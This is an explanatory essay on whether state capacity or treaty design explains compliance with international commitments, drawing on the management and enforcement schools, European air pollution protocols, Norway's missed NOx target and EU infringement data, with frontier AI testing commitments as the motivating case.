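# Whether state capacity or treaty design decides if international AI safety commitments hold

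## Rival explanations of why states keep or break commitments

Governments make promises to one another in treaties, joint declarations and summit statements, and they keep some far better than others. Lawyers and political scientists have argued about why since at least the early 1990s, mostly in relation to trade, arms control and the environment. The same argument now applies to artificial intelligence.

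Suppose two states make the same commitment on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Each promises that any company on its territory will test such a model for dangerous abilities before release and give the results to a public authority. One state employs several hundred engineers and inspectors who can check those results, and the other employs none. Most people would expect the well-staffed state to be more likely to comply, and they may be right, but compliance also depends on whether any company in either country builds such models, what would be lost by delaying a release, and whether other states would notice a breach and respond to it. Some of these factors are features of the state and others of the agreement, and scholars disagree about which matter most for compliance.

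### What the terms mean

A commitment is a promise that a government or a company makes to other states or in an international forum, whether or not the promise is legally binding. A state that has formally accepted a treaty is a party to it.

Compliance is behaviour that matches what a commitment requires, whatever caused the behaviour. *Compliance with International Agreements* (Simmons, 1998) distinguishes it from implementation, which is the adoption of domestic rules to bring compliance about. A state can implement a commitment without achieving compliance, for example by passing a law that nobody obeys. Compliance also differs from effectiveness, which is the change in behaviour or in the underlying problem that the commitment caused. *On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993) notes that the parties to the whaling convention once kept fully to their quotas, but the whale population still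 crashed because the quotas were too high.

In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) define a commitment's depth as how far it requires a state to depart from what it would have done anyway. Nobody can observe what the state would have done, so they suggest using either the situation at signing or a projection of the earlier trend, and they admit that both are crude.

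Compliance and effectiveness can differ widely. In an invented example, a treaty requires two states to cut a pollutant to 30% below its level in a baseline year, when each emitted 100 units. State A's heavy industry has since closed, while State B's is booming.

| | State A | State B |
|---|---|---|
| Emissions in the baseline year | 100 | 100 |
| Limit under the treaty | 70 | 70 |
| Emissions without the treaty | 60 | 130 |
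| Emissions with the treaty | 60 | 80 |
| Depth (cut the treaty requires) | 0 | 60 |
| Effect (cut the treaty causes) | 0 | 50 |
| Complies? | Yes | No |

State A complies without any effort, while State B cuts 50 units that it would otherwise have emitted and still counts as a violator. Something like State A's position has occurred in practice. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change used 1990 as its baseline, and Meyer (2014) explains in *How Compliance Understates Effectiveness* that this credited Russia with the huge fall in emissions that followed the collapse of the Soviet economy.

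State capacity is a government's ability to carry out its decisions, which depends on skilled officials, money, information and legal reach. Willingness is how much a government wants to comply, compared with its competing goals. Monitoring means gathering information about what parties do, from their own reports or from independent sources. Verification is monitoring strong enough for one party to trust that another is complying.

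Treaty design covers what a treaty formally requires, of whom and by when, how anyone checks compliance, and what follows a violation. Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues, in *Is There a ‘Depth versus Participation’ Dilemma in International Cooperation?*, look at how specific the obligations are and whether the text provides for monitoring, penalties, assistance, a secretariat or dispute settlement. Kalfagianni and Young (2022), in *The politics of multilateral environmental agreements*, a review of 147 articles, observe that the rules in use often differ from the written terms because governments keep pursuing their own interests after they sign.

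### The management school

Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes, two American lawyers, gave the best-known statement of the view that most non-compliance comes from lack of capacity, unclear rules or changed circumstances. They assume that states generally tend to keep their treaties, and they acknowledge that they can't prove this by counting cases. For example, there is no clear way to weigh Iraq's respect for the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait. They think the opposite belief, that states keep their word only when it suits them, is equally impossible to prove.

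Chayes and Chayes give fairly practical reasons for assuming that states generally intend to comply with treaties. Officials have little time, and following an existing rule takes less of it than reconsidering every month whether the rule still serves the state's interests. A state need not sign a treaty that goes against its interests, and years of bargaining among ministries and governments usually shape the text to fit them. Governments also feel some duty to obey the law. Chayes and Chayes argue that it would otherwise be hard to explain why governments draft treaties so carefully.

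If states mostly mean to comply, something else must explain the violations. One possible explanation is vague treaty language. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the main postwar trade treaty, forbade import quotas. When American steelmakers demanded protection, the Nixon administration's lawyers devised an arrangement under which Japanese producers "volunteered" to limit their own sales. Lawyers could disagree in good faith about whether this broke the treaty. Another possible explanation is that changing an economy takes years, so measuring compliance soon after signing makes the record look worse than it will turn out to be.

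Capacity is the explanation that matters most for the two states with unequal inspectorates. Chayes and Chayes distinguish between commitments that restrain governments themselves and commitments that require governments to regulate private parties. The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 prohibits nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. Only governments conduct such tests, and any government, however poor, can refrain. To keep a promise to cut sulphur dioxide by 30%, a state has to change what power companies and drivers do, so it must write regulations, find people who understand them and make private parties obey. A promise to have companies test their AI models is plainly of this second kind, whereas a government's promise not to build some system itself would be closer to the test ban. Regulating private parties can be difficult even for wealthy states. United Nations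 inspectors found that Iraq's nuclear weapons programme had drawn on suppliers in the United States and West Germany, which presumably had as much will and ability to control exports as any country.

Chayes and Chayes base their remedies on the causes of noncompliance they identify. Clearer procedures for resolving disputes address vague language, money and technical help address weak capacity, and openness about what each party is doing brings policy into line over time. They have little faith in sanctions, which are costly, hard to organise and of doubtful use. They prefer to keep questioning a suspected violator until it runs out of reasons for its conduct.

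Their main example is a Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed early-warning radars only along the edge of a country's territory, facing outward, but this one stood some 700 kilometres from the border and pointed across Siberia. After years of American complaints, the Soviet government admitted the breach and agreed to eliminate the radar. The case supports persuasion as an explanation, though perhaps less clearly than they suggest. By their own account, the United States had also tied the matter to progress on future arms agreements, so Soviet leaders had something to lose by holding out.

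### The enforcement school

Downs and colleagues accept most of the management school's facts, including that compliance is generally good and penalties are rare. They deny that this shows penalties are unnecessary, and they use a story about school orchestras to explain why.

A low rate of treaty violations may mean only that the treaties ask for little. States choose which treaties to write, and they seldom spend years negotiating one that they expect everybody to break. Similarly, school orchestras that rehearse less choose easier pieces, so they may play about as few wrong notes as orchestras that rehearse more, even if the lost rehearsals have done harm.

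The enforcement school holds that states break deep commitments when they gain by doing so, so penalties are needed. In the supporting model, from Downs and colleagues, two countries would each charge a 100% tariff without an agreement. Both gain if both cut their tariffs, but each gains more if it cheats while the other complies. As the agreed cut gets larger, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the deal. The only deterrent is the injured country's threat to withdraw its own cuts. With the numbers used in the model, a threat to withdraw them for two periods is enough to protect a 5% cut, but even a threat to withdraw them forever cannot protect a cut of more than about 37%. These figures depend on the model's assumptions, including that a gain next period is worth 95% of the same gain today, but deeper agreements need heavier punishment whatever the exact percentages.

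They add that the violator must lose at least as much from the punishment as it gains from the violation, regardless of the harm to the victim, so the punishment need not be fair. Lost trade or a neighbour's retaliation is enough without a world court, and they suspect that such decentralised penalties work best.

They chose their historical cases to challenge the management school, and some of them do. The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s limited the tonnage of warships. It let the United States convert battle cruisers into aircraft carriers of up to 33,000 tons, but the *Lexington* and *Saratoga* came out closer to 36,000. Japan's cruiser *Atago* exceeded its announced size by a fifth. Neither vague wording nor a shortage of competent shipbuilders can explain the excess tonnage. In fisheries, the main violators were often rich states that could have afforded to monitor their catches,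 but they saw little point in restraining their own fleets while others kept fishing.

The arms treaties from the end of the Cold War are harder for the enforcement school to explain. START, the strategic arms reduction agreement, cut nuclear warheads by about 40% without any provision for penalties. Downs and colleagues reply that the Soviet system that had built up the arsenal no longer existed, so the earlier trend is the wrong baseline and the cuts were shallower than they look. That may be true of START, but it is less plausible for the treaty that eliminated intermediate-range missiles, which the two sides signed in 1987, when the Soviet Union still existed. The disagreement also shows a weakness in the concept of depth, because whether a treaty counts as deep depends heavily on who estimates what would have happened without it.

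### What each side says to the other

Chayes and Chayes anticipated the charge of shallowness. They agree that governments write looser agreements when they doubt that everyone will comply, but see a loose agreement as a possible first step. The 1985 convention on the ozone layer contained no substantive obligations, but by 1990 its members had agreed to phase out the main ozone-depleting chemicals. On this view, starting with a demanding treaty that included penalties might have kept out the states whose behavior needed to change.

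Downs and colleagues answer by looking at fields where the rules have tightened and asking whether enforcement did too. Trade is their best example. Under the GATT, either party to a dispute could veto the ruling, and members authorised sanctions only once in the treaty's history. When governments agreed to much deeper cuts in trade barriers in the 1990s, they also created the World Trade Organization, where a ruling takes effect unless every member votes to reject it and retaliation follows almost automatically. The timing fits their theory well, but it doesn't quite show that the deeper cuts would have failed without the stronger penalties, since governments keen on free trade might have wanted both.

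Both schools favour monitoring, but for different reasons. The management school holds that openness alone does much to secure compliance, because a government that expects discovery expects to gain less from cheating and will have to explain itself in public. The enforcement school thinks discovery matters mainly for the reaction it provokes. American officials missed most of Japan's naval violations between the wars, and domestic politics kept them from responding effectively to those they knew about or suspected.

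Downs and colleagues also think that changes in technology, prices, ideas and domestic politics have done more for compliance than dispute settlement and enforcement combined, a concession that people tend to forget when they quote the debate. They stress penalties because negotiators can write them into a treaty, unlike a fall in the price of clean technology.

### The selection effect

States join and write treaties they already expect to keep, which creates a bias called the selection effect. Parties to a treaty will then behave better than other states even if the treaty does nothing.

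von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, compares it to a badly run drug trial. If doctors let people decide for themselves whether to take a medicine, the sick will take it and the healthy will not, and a comparison of the two groups afterwards will say very little about the medicine. Medical researchers get round this by assigning patients at random. Nobody can assign states to treaties at random.

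A government that accepts Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's founding treaty promises not to restrict payments abroad for ordinary transactions such as imports. In yearly records of up to 133 countries from 1967 to 1997, governments that had accepted the article imposed restrictions in 350 of 1,354 cases, or 26%. Governments that had not accepted it did so in 1,326 of 1,746 cases, or 76%. The promise probably does not explain the whole gap of 50 percentage points, because von Stein found that among states that eventually signed, the share with restrictions dropped from 70% to 31% about four years before they signed. The Fund also encouraged countries to sign once they had removed their restrictions.

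The promise may still have had an effect. Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, point out that a treaty can both screen states and constrain them. A government that intends to sign may change its policy early so that it can comply, in which case the treaty caused some of that change. A government that was sincere when it signed may later be tempted to break its commitment in a crisis it did not foresee, and the reputation it has staked gives it a reason to comply. The two sides also disagree about how much of the gap remains statistically after accounting for selection.

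A high compliance rate is weak evidence that a treaty works until it is clear which states joined and how much they had to change.

### A two-part test

The two schools can be put side by side with a little algebra. A state is able to comply if

k ≥ r

where k is its capacity and r is the capacity that the commitment requires. It is willing to comply if

c ≤ p × s

where c is the net cost of complying, p is the chance that others detect a violation and s is the loss that follows if they do. A state that passes both parts should comply. The management school expects most failures to lie in the first part, and the enforcement school expects failures of deep commitments to lie in the second.

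Invented figures for the two states discussed earlier illustrate the difference between being unable and being unwilling to keep an AI commitment. The well-staffed state has 300 qualified people and needs only 60, so it is able to comply. However, it is home to a leading developer, and full testing would delay a release at a net cost of $2 billion. The chance of detection is 0.2 and the loss on detection is $5 billion, so the expected penalty is only $1 billion and the state is unwilling to comply. The unstaffed state is willing, because compliance would cost it $10 million against an expected penalty of $200 million, but it lacks the 20 people it needs to oversee its one small developer.

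Both states break the commitment, but the remedy for one would not help the other. Lending the unstaffed state 20 inspectors would let it comply, while giving the well-staffed state another 200 would change nothing. If better monitoring raised the chance of detection to 0.4, the well-staffed state's expected penalty would reach $2 billion, just enough to make it willing to comply. The expected penalty is the chance of detection (p) multiplied by the size of the penalty (s), so there is no deterrent if either is zero.

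If the unstaffed state had no developer, r and c would both be close to zero. It would comply from the day it signed, as State A did with its closed factories, and the commitment would have no effect there.

Some of the five quantities come mainly from the treaty and some from the state, but few come purely from one.

| Quantity | What the treaty sets | What the state brings |
|---|---|---|
| k, capacity | Any money, training or staff that it provides | Officials, budget, information, legal powers |
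| r, requirement | The task, the deadline and the proof of compliance | How much there is to regulate |
| c, net cost | How large a change it demands, and any payment for making it | Its industries, its politics and its own benefit from complying |
| p, chance of detection | Reporting, inspection and measurement | How open its society is to outsiders |
| s, loss | Penalties and lost privileges | How much it depends on other states and on its reputation |

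The test also shows why shallow treaties are poor evidence. Where c is zero or less, a state will be willing to comply even without monitoring or penalties, so both schools predict good compliance. The informative cases are those where c is clearly positive and the parties clearly differ in capacity.

This is a simplification, and a rough one in places. It treats capacity as a single number, although a country may have excellent chemists and ineffective courts. The test gives a yes or a no, but real states often comply in part or late. It also assumes that everyone agrees on what r is, which vague treaty language can prevent. Finally, it treats a government as a single decision-maker, although the environment and finance ministries may want opposite things.

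The two parts affect each other. A skilled administration can lower c by finding cheaper ways to comply, but it can also serve a rival goal that the government prefers, as Norway's did when the country missed a 2010 air pollution target while expanding its oil industry. The sense of duty that Chayes and Chayes emphasise is the hardest to fit in. One could count it as a benefit of complying and subtract it from c, but doing so after the fact could explain any outcome without predicting it, so an estimate of c has to rest on what was known before the state complied or failed to.

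## European air pollution protocols: capable states that missed targets

Under five of Europe's air pollution treaties, the more capable states did worse, on average, at meeting their commitments. These treaties allow a fairly direct test of whether capable states keep more of their commitments, because each sets every party a figure for its emissions, so compliance can be checked with simple arithmetic, and the parties range from Luxembourg to Ukraine.

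### The protocols and what follows a breach

In the 1960s scientists began to link sulphur emissions from continental Europe to the acidification of Scandinavian lakes. Several governments doubted the link until new studies confirmed it in the 1970s, as Isaksen (2018) recounts in *Have international pollution protocols made a difference?* In 1979 governments signed the Convention on Long-range Transboundary Air Pollution, which obliged them only to "endeavour" to limit pollution. Later protocols set numerical targets, and each state could choose whether to join them.

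| Protocol | Pollutants | Main target |
|---|---|---|
| Helsinki, 1985 | Sulphur dioxide | 30% below the 1980 level by 1993 |
| Sofia, 1988 | Nitrogen oxides | No higher than in 1987 by 1994 |
| Geneva, 1991 | Volatile organic compounds | For most parties, 30% below a base year between 1984 and 1990, by 1999 |
| Oslo, 1994 | Sulphur dioxide | A separate ceiling for each state, mainly for 2000 |
| Gothenburg, 1999 | Sulphur dioxide, nitrogen oxides, volatile organic compounds, ammonia | A separate ceiling for each state and pollutant for 2010 |

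Nitrogen oxides come mostly from burning fuel. Volatile organic compounds are vapours from sources such as solvents, paint and crude oil, and they help form ground-level ozone. The Oslo and Gothenburg ceilings differ between states because negotiators considered the cost of cuts and the damage each country's pollution caused.

Monitoring is fairly good. Under a 1984 protocol, governments pay for a joint programme that collects emissions data, measures pollutants in air and rain, and models where the pollution travels. But there are hardly any penalties. A committee examines suspected breaches and reports to the convention's Executive Body, which can express disapproval.

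Norway reported its own breach of the Geneva Protocol. A 2003 decision on the case refers to earlier decisions from 2001 and 2002 and to the concern already expressed, according to the *Report of the Twenty-First Session of the Executive Body* from UNECE, the United Nations commission that hosts the convention. The case was still open in 2008, according to UNECE's *Eleventh Report of the Implementation Committee* (2008). The Executive Body also issued a decision every year from 2002 to 2005 on Greece, which had exceeded its nitrogen oxide limit, and UNECE's *Decision 2005/4 concerning compliance by Greece* records that the country was still exceeding it. When Denmark announced that it would breach a related protocol for many more years, the Executive Body was "disappointed", according to Ågren's *Air pollution abatement*.

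On the two-part test, p is fairly high but s is close to zero, so the expected penalty is tiny. A government will comply only if compliance requires almost no sacrifice or if it faces domestic pressure to do so.

Governments may have electoral reasons to write treaties like this. In Battaglini and Harstad's model (*The Political Economy of Weak Treaties*, 2016), a "green" party in office negotiates a treaty just before an election. If the penalty is high enough, either party would comply afterwards, so the treaty gives voters no reason to prefer one to the other. With a lower penalty, the typical voter still wants to comply but the rival party would not, so voters who want the treaty kept have to re-elect the government that signed it. A less environmentally minded government can gain the same advantage by setting the penalty so low that the typical voter would rather accept it than comply.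 Both kinds of government end up signing treaties that are ambitious and weak. If that is right, a signature is poor evidence of how willing the state will be to comply ten years later.

### Capacity and compliance across 176 targets

The best evidence on capacity comes from a dataset of 176 targets that 31 European states accepted under the five protocols. Each combination of state, protocol and pollutant counts as a separate target, so Germany has four under the Gothenburg Protocol alone.

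The data measure compliance in two ways. The first is whether emissions in the deadline year were at or below the target. The second is the distance from the target, so a state 10% over its limit scores −0.10 and a state 10% under it scores +0.10. Ambition is a state's emissions when governments adopted the protocol, divided by the state's target. Including it accounts for slack targets, which a state can meet by doing nothing.

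Germany's nitrogen oxide target under the Gothenburg Protocol shows how the measures work. In 1999, German emissions were 83% above the 2010 ceiling, which gives an ambition score of 1.83. In 2010, they were still 23.4% above it, which gives a compliance score of −0.234.

- The cut Germany made: 183 − 123.4 = 59.6, or 33% of its 1999 emissions.
- The cut it needed: 183 − 100 = 83, or 45% of its 1999 emissions.

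Germany missed its ceiling of 1,081,000 tonnes, although it made about 72% of the required cut. The required cut was some 640,000 tonnes a year, roughly four times Norway's total emissions allowance.

State capacity is harder to measure than emissions. The main measure is the World Bank's Government Effectiveness indicator, which summarises perceptions of a country's public services, civil service and policymaking on a scale from about −2.5 to 2.5. The alternative is income per person, on the assumption that rich states can afford good administrations. Both are averages over the years between a protocol's adoption and its deadline.

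Twelve regressions estimate how compliance varies with capacity among states whose targets were equally ambitious. Six measure compliance by distance from the target and six use the yes-or-no measure. Within each set, three regressions use one measure of capacity and three use the other. Some also control for economic growth, EU membership, how easily domestic opponents can block a government, and the share of the pollution landing in a country that came from its own sources.

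In the simplest model, a one-point increase in government effectiveness, about the gap between Finland and Portugal, is associated with a 0.108-point lower compliance score. If both countries had a ceiling of 100,000 tonnes and equally ambitious targets, the model would predict emissions about 10,800 tonnes higher in Finland than in Portugal.

The estimate for capacity is negative in all twelve models, though it is only weakly significant in two and not significant in one. It stays negative when expert ratings of public administration replace the main measures, and when the models allow for differences between protocols or between pollutants. More ambitious targets also went with worse compliance, as the enforcement school would expect. Almost no other factor made a detectable difference.

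Something else that differs between rich and poor parties might explain this pattern, since states were not assigned their capacity at random, so it doesn't show that greater capacity makes a country pollute more. The obvious candidate is the collapse of communist economies around 1990, which cut emissions in some of the less capable states independently of policy. The ambition measure doesn't account for the collapse in the case of the Helsinki and Sofia protocols, because it uses emissions at the time of adoption, and both were adopted earlier. The models that include economic growth help, but missing data shrink the sample, to 99 targets in the smallest of the models that use distance from the target.

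The Gothenburg results make the collapse a less convincing explanation. Governments adopted that protocol in 1999, after the worst of the collapse, and a separate analysis of Gothenburg alone also finds no positive effect of capacity. The management school's other explanations are not much stronger for Gothenburg. The ceilings were plain numbers that nobody disputed, the parties had eleven years to meet them, and unexpected developments explain only a small part of the failures.

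Most of these states have middling or high capacity by world standards, so the results offer little evidence about states that can barely regulate, where a few more competent officials might matter enormously. The states studied still vary widely. Between 1985 and 1993, income per person in Ukraine, the poorest party to Helsinki, was only 9.4% of Luxembourg's.

### How Norway missed its 2010 target

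Norway had led the campaign against acid rain, and it had the money and expertise to meet its obligations. The 1999 Gothenburg Protocol limited its nitrogen oxide emissions to 156,000 tonnes in 2010. Those emissions peaked at 224,000 tonnes in 1999, so Norway needed to cut them by 30%.

The government knew early on what meeting the target would require. A 1999 study for its pollution authority estimated the cost at 200–300 million kroner a year and found that the technology was available. Expert groups warned repeatedly that the country would miss the target by a wide margin without stronger policies. Officials proposed a tax on nitrogen oxides to environment and finance ministers several times, but for years the government did not adopt one.

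Other parts of the same administration were active and effective in promoting oil and gas. In 2003 the government sped up the licensing of oil and gas production, extended tax incentives for exploration to more companies, and lifted restrictions on trading shares in existing projects. Petroleum production had grown considerably during the 1990s and early 2000s, and estimates of remaining resources kept rising as technology improved. Extraction burns a lot of fuel, and in 2010 stationary combustion in oil and gas produced 27% of Norway's nitrogen oxides, about as much as domestic shipping and fishing.

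Harald Rensvik, the senior civil servant in the environment ministry from 1996 to 2011, later said that each ministry had capable people who could find good ways to reach its own goal, and that when ministries disagreed, political backing decided whose plan went ahead. The oil industry usually had more backing than the environment did.

Norway's policy changed after an environmentalist party gained influence over the issue in 2005. The country introduced a NOx tax in 2007. *Cutting NOx emissions*, by the environmental group AirClim, attributes the tax to the need to cut emissions quickly before the 2010 deadline. In 2008 the state made an agreement with 14 business organisations, and a new fund began paying for cleaner equipment, but little time was left. Statistics Norway's *Challenging NOX target* (2008) reported that emissions were 191,000 tonnes in 2006 and still had to fall by 18%. The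 government conceded in *Utslippstak for forurensende gasser innlemmet i EØS-avtalen*, a declaration on adopting the EU's emission ceilings, that Norway would miss the 2010 target.

Norway emitted 185,900 tonnes of NOx that year, 19% over the ceiling, according to Statistics Norway's *Norway failed to achieve NOx obligations* (2012). The fund's projects had saved about 12,000 tonnes, though they started late. Norway had made a little over half of the cut it needed from its 1999 peak.

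Norway did meet its three other Gothenburg ceilings. Its emissions of volatile organic compounds, which had long breached the Geneva Protocol, ended up 28% below the Gothenburg ceiling. Statistics Norway credits part of the fall to better methods of loading oil, so the oil industry's technical skill could also help cut pollution when doing so didn't interfere with production.

The enforcement school also has trouble explaining the late tax, because Norway adopted a costly policy although no other state was going to punish it for not doing so. The 2005 change in government doesn't fully explain the timing either, because nitrogen oxide emissions fell even faster after that year in all ten of the other northern and western European parties. Perhaps the approaching deadline made governments take the obligation more seriously, whoever was in office. If so, intermediate deadlines might have helped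 more than extra expertise.

### Does capacity serve whichever goal wins?

The Norwegian case suggests an explanation for the negative estimates. A capable administration is good at carrying out whatever its political leaders prioritize, whether that is reducing emissions or expanding oil production or another polluting activity. Capacity would then worsen compliance in a state that is reluctant to comply and has a competing goal its administration can advance.

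A little algebra shows what this implies. Suppose that each extra point of capacity adds g to emissions by helping industry grow, and removes w × a by making environmental policy work better. Here a is the cut that the extra capacity makes possible, and w is the share of it that the government chooses to carry out. The change in emissions for each point of capacity is then

g − w × a

With made-up values of g = 4 and a = 10, each extra point of capacity raises emissions by 2 units under a reluctant government (w = 0.2) and lowers them by 4 units under a keen one (w = 0.8). The effect changes sign at w = 0.4. A regression that leaves out w estimates only the average effect. In a sample split evenly between these two kinds of government, that average would be a fall of 1 unit, and capacity would seem to help everywhere. The real estimates could be negative for this reason only if reluctance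 were common, or competing goals very polluting, across much of Europe, which one Norwegian case can't establish.

The dataset has no measure of willingness, so it cannot be used to test the explanation, which was devised after the puzzling results to fit them. Willingness is also hard to measure. The usual candidates are democracy and environmental values, but either would probably have classed Norway as willing, and inferring reluctance from the missed target would be circular.

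In Norway, at least, the evidence predates the deadline. Ministers knew the likely cost and rejected the tax anyway, so unwillingness is a convincing explanation of why the country missed its target. We can only guess whether a less competent Norway would have polluted less, because that depends on how much oil it would have extracted with worse officials. A proper test would need similar histories of several countries, including some that wanted to meet their targets, where capacity ought to help.

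### Whether the protocols reduced emissions

Even protocols that states broke might have reduced emissions, and researchers have reached sharply different answers on whether these did.

Isaksen gives the most favourable estimate for the first three protocols. The study compares each country that ratified with a "synthetic" twin, a weighted mix of countries that did not. The weights are chosen so that the twin's emissions follow the real country's as closely as possible before the protocol, and any later gap is the estimated effect. Isaksen leaves out Germany and the former Soviet and Yugoslav states, among others, to keep the collapse of communism from distorting the results. After ten years, emissions were 22% below those of the twins for Helsinki, 18% for Sofia and 20% for Geneva.

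Isaksen also compares average emissions near each deadline with the targets, so depth and effect can be calculated separately. The figures below are percentages of base-year emissions, and the Geneva column uses the 30% target that most parties chose.

| | Helsinki | Sofia | Geneva |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change required | −30 | 0 | −30 |
| Change in the synthetic twins | −27 | +20 | −20.5 |
| Actual change | −49 | 0 | −37.5 |
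| Depth (extra cut required) | 3 | 20 | 9.5 |
| Effect (extra cut made) | 22 | 20 | 17 |

If these estimates are right, the Helsinki Protocol required almost nothing beyond what would have happened anyway, yet its parties cut emissions by far more than it required. That would be surprising if shallow treaties had no effect.

The Helsinki estimate depends heavily on the starting date, however. Isaksen counts from 1980, just after the convention, because governments may have cut sulphur in anticipation of a protocol. Nearly all of the gap opened within five years, by about the time the protocol was ready to sign in 1985. Counting from 1987, when the protocol came into force, shows no significant effect. Isaksen acknowledges that governments may instead have signed because they were already cutting sulphur, which is the selection effect again. The result is better evidence for the effect of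 the whole process of cooperation than for the effect of the protocol's own terms.

Studies using other methods reach different results. In *Do Collective Actions Clear Common Air?*, Aakvik and Tjøtta (2007) compared changes in sulphur emissions between states that joined and those that did not, across 30 countries. They checked their estimates against 1,000 imaginary protocols with randomly chosen members. Helsinki appeared to reduce emissions by about 3% a year and its successor, Oslo, by about 4%. But in their 2011 published version, which controlled for each country's trend, neither effect was significant. Isaksen objects that such controls absorb the effect being studied, and shows that adding them can eliminate the Helsinki estimate. Battaglini and Harstad cite research that found no net environmental benefit from Gothenburg.

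Tveit, Hovi and Stiansen (2023) found in *Screening or constraining?* that parties to three of the protocols met the targets more often than states that stayed out, even after allowing for how ambitious the targets were. This suggests that joining changed behaviour, though the states that joined may already have been keener to cut emissions, in ways the data don't capture.

Researchers disagree about whether the Sofia Protocol reduced emissions. Bratberg, Tjøtta and Øines (2003), in *Do voluntary international environmental agreements work?*, found that it cut nitrogen oxides by about 2.4% a year more than would otherwise have happened. However, many of its parties belonged to the European Community, which adopted a directive limiting pollution from large combustion plants in November 1988, within weeks of the protocol. *The relative effectiveness of overlapping international institutions*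 separates the protocol's effect from that of EU law and attributes the apparent effect of the protocol to EU law, probably because the EU can enforce its rules. Isaksen suggests that the protocol may have helped to bring the directive about, in which case it deserves some of the credit. Even then, the cuts would have come through law that the EU could enforce against its members. Norway, outside the EU, faced no such pressure over its Gothenburg ceiling while it was turning down the tax. *The EU to act on NOx from shipping* (2007), by the Norwegian environmental group Bellona, notes that no domestic court would have held the government to the ceiling.

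## EU environmental law: the same rules, unequal administrations

European Union members have very different administrations but largely the same environmental laws. The European Commission, the EU's executive, monitors every member, and the European Court of Justice rules on violations. When one member breaks far more of these laws than another, the difference must come largely from the states or from what a particular law demands of them.

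The selection effect is also weaker here. A government could decline to join an air pollution protocol, but an EU member has to accept nearly the whole body of EU law, including laws it voted against. In 1990 Germany was the only government to oppose a directive giving citizens access to environmental information, as Börzel recounts in *Why Noncompliance* (2021), and the directive bound Germany anyway. (A directive sets a result and leaves each state to pass its own law to achieve it.)

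The same law can demand more of some countries than others. A 1991 directive required EU members to collect and treat urban waste water. Two-thirds of Spain's treatment plants fell short of the standard at the time, and Spain planned to fix this with about €10.8 billion of public investment, five times what it had spent between 1985 and 1993. Governments also bargain over what a directive says. Britain already assessed the environmental impact of large projects when the EU proposed to make this compulsory, but still negotiated a shorter list of projects requiring assessment. Germany had no comparable system, won no such concessions, and did not finish changing its law until 2001, fourteen years after the assessment directive took effect.

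### From first letter to fine

A case usually starts with a complaint from a citizen, company or campaign group, or with the Commission's own enquiries. If a state fails to report the national law that puts a directive into effect, the Commission opens a case automatically. The procedure then has up to five steps:

1. The Commission sends a letter of formal notice, and the state has one or two months to reply. The contents stay confidential.
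2. If the reply doesn't settle the matter, the Commission issues a reasoned opinion, which explains how it thinks the state broke the law and sets a deadline for putting it right. At this point it makes the dispute public.
3. The Commission can refer the case to the Court, usually after a last attempt at a settlement.
4. The Court decides whether the state broke the law.
5. If the state ignores the judgment, the Commission can bring a second case and ask for a lump sum or a daily fine. The amount depends on the scope and length of the violation and on the state's means.

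Few infringement cases end in a financial penalty. Börzel counts 13,367 that reached a reasoned opinion between 1978 and 2017. The Commission referred 4,044 of them to the Court and withdrew 1,635 of those before judgment. The Court ruled on 2,304 and found against the state in 92% of them. Fewer than 100 returned to the Court a second time, and most of those ended in a financial penalty. Italy faced penalties over waste water after almost two decades, when 80 urban areas still lacked proper systems. The process is slow, but in the two-part test it makes the loss that follows detection (s) larger than it was under the air pollution protocols.

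### Efficient officials matter more than money

*Obstinate and Inefficient* (Börzel, Hofmann and colleagues, 2010) used data on more than 6,300 violations from 1978 to 1999 to test whether power, capacity or respect for the law best explains why some members break EU law more often than others. It found that explaining the differences required both power and capacity. States with more votes in the Council, where governments adopt EU laws, violated more of them, while the size of a state's economy made no difference. The best compliers were small countries with efficient bureaucracies. Britain had about as much political power as Italy but a much more efficient administration, and it complied far better.

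Among the measures of state capacity, bureaucratic efficiency was associated with violations, but national wealth and the money available to a government were not. France and Italy are among the EU's richest members, yet they complied about as badly as Greece and Portugal. This is likely because carrying out an EU law often requires several ministries and levels of government to pool their staff and expertise, which a rich state can be bad at.

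How a case proceeds after a state is caught breaking EU law helps to separate inability from unwillingness. *Opinions, Referrals, and Judgments* (Börzel, Hofmann and Panke, 2009) followed cases against the 12 oldest members through the EU's infringement procedure. Italy, France, Belgium and Greece accounted for 49% of reasoned opinions, 57% of referrals, 60% of judgments and 67% of cases in which a state had failed to obey a first judgment.

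Portugal, which had a weak administration and few votes, also received many reasoned opinions, but it settled its cases in 1.1 years on average, faster than anyone else. Germany took 2 years and Italy 2.1. Portugal therefore looks like a state that often failed by accident and complied once somebody pointed out the problem, as the management school would expect. Germany had enough officials to comply sooner, and its long cases fit the enforcement school's view that some states are powerful enough to delay compliance.

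### Votes, officials and hostile voters

Börzel's 2021 book considers political controversy as well as power and capacity. Its main regression compares the 15 members that joined before 2004 with one another in each year from 1979 to 2012, by how many reasoned opinions they received. Voting power is how often a state's votes would turn a losing coalition into a winning one. Bureaucratic quality rates officials' expertise, recruitment and independence from political pressure. The percentages below are calculated from the regression's coefficients and can't be compared with one another, because the measures use different scales.

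| A one-point rise in | Change in reasoned opinions |
|---|---|
| Voting power | 7% more |
| Bureaucratic quality | 4% fewer |
| Income per person | No detectable change |
| Public opposition to EU membership | 2% fewer |
| Parliament's role in passing EU directives into national law | 0.6% more |

Surprisingly, countries whose publics are more hostile to the EU tend to comply better with its laws. Börzel's explanation is that a government with hostile voters can credibly tell other governments that it couldn't get a demanding law accepted at home. It obtains a less demanding law and then has less reason to break it. In the terms of the two-part test, hostile voters reduce c, the net cost of complying, before the law is adopted. Austria doesn't fit this explanation well. Its public was almost as hostile as Britain's, but its compliance was mediocre, and Börzel leaves open why its government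 did not bargain in the same way.

Controversy after a law passes has the opposite effect. Irish farmers and landowners fiercely opposed the 1992 habitats directive, which protects threatened plants and animals, and Ireland put it into national law late and incompletely. Ireland introduced the directive on access to environmental information, which met no such opposition there, fairly smoothly. In Germany, regional and local authorities feared a flood of requests for documents, and the country resisted carrying out that directive properly for almost ten years. Differences in capacity can't explain why the same Irish administration handled one directive well and the other badly, or why Germany, with its efficient administration, resisted a law that Ireland managed to introduce.

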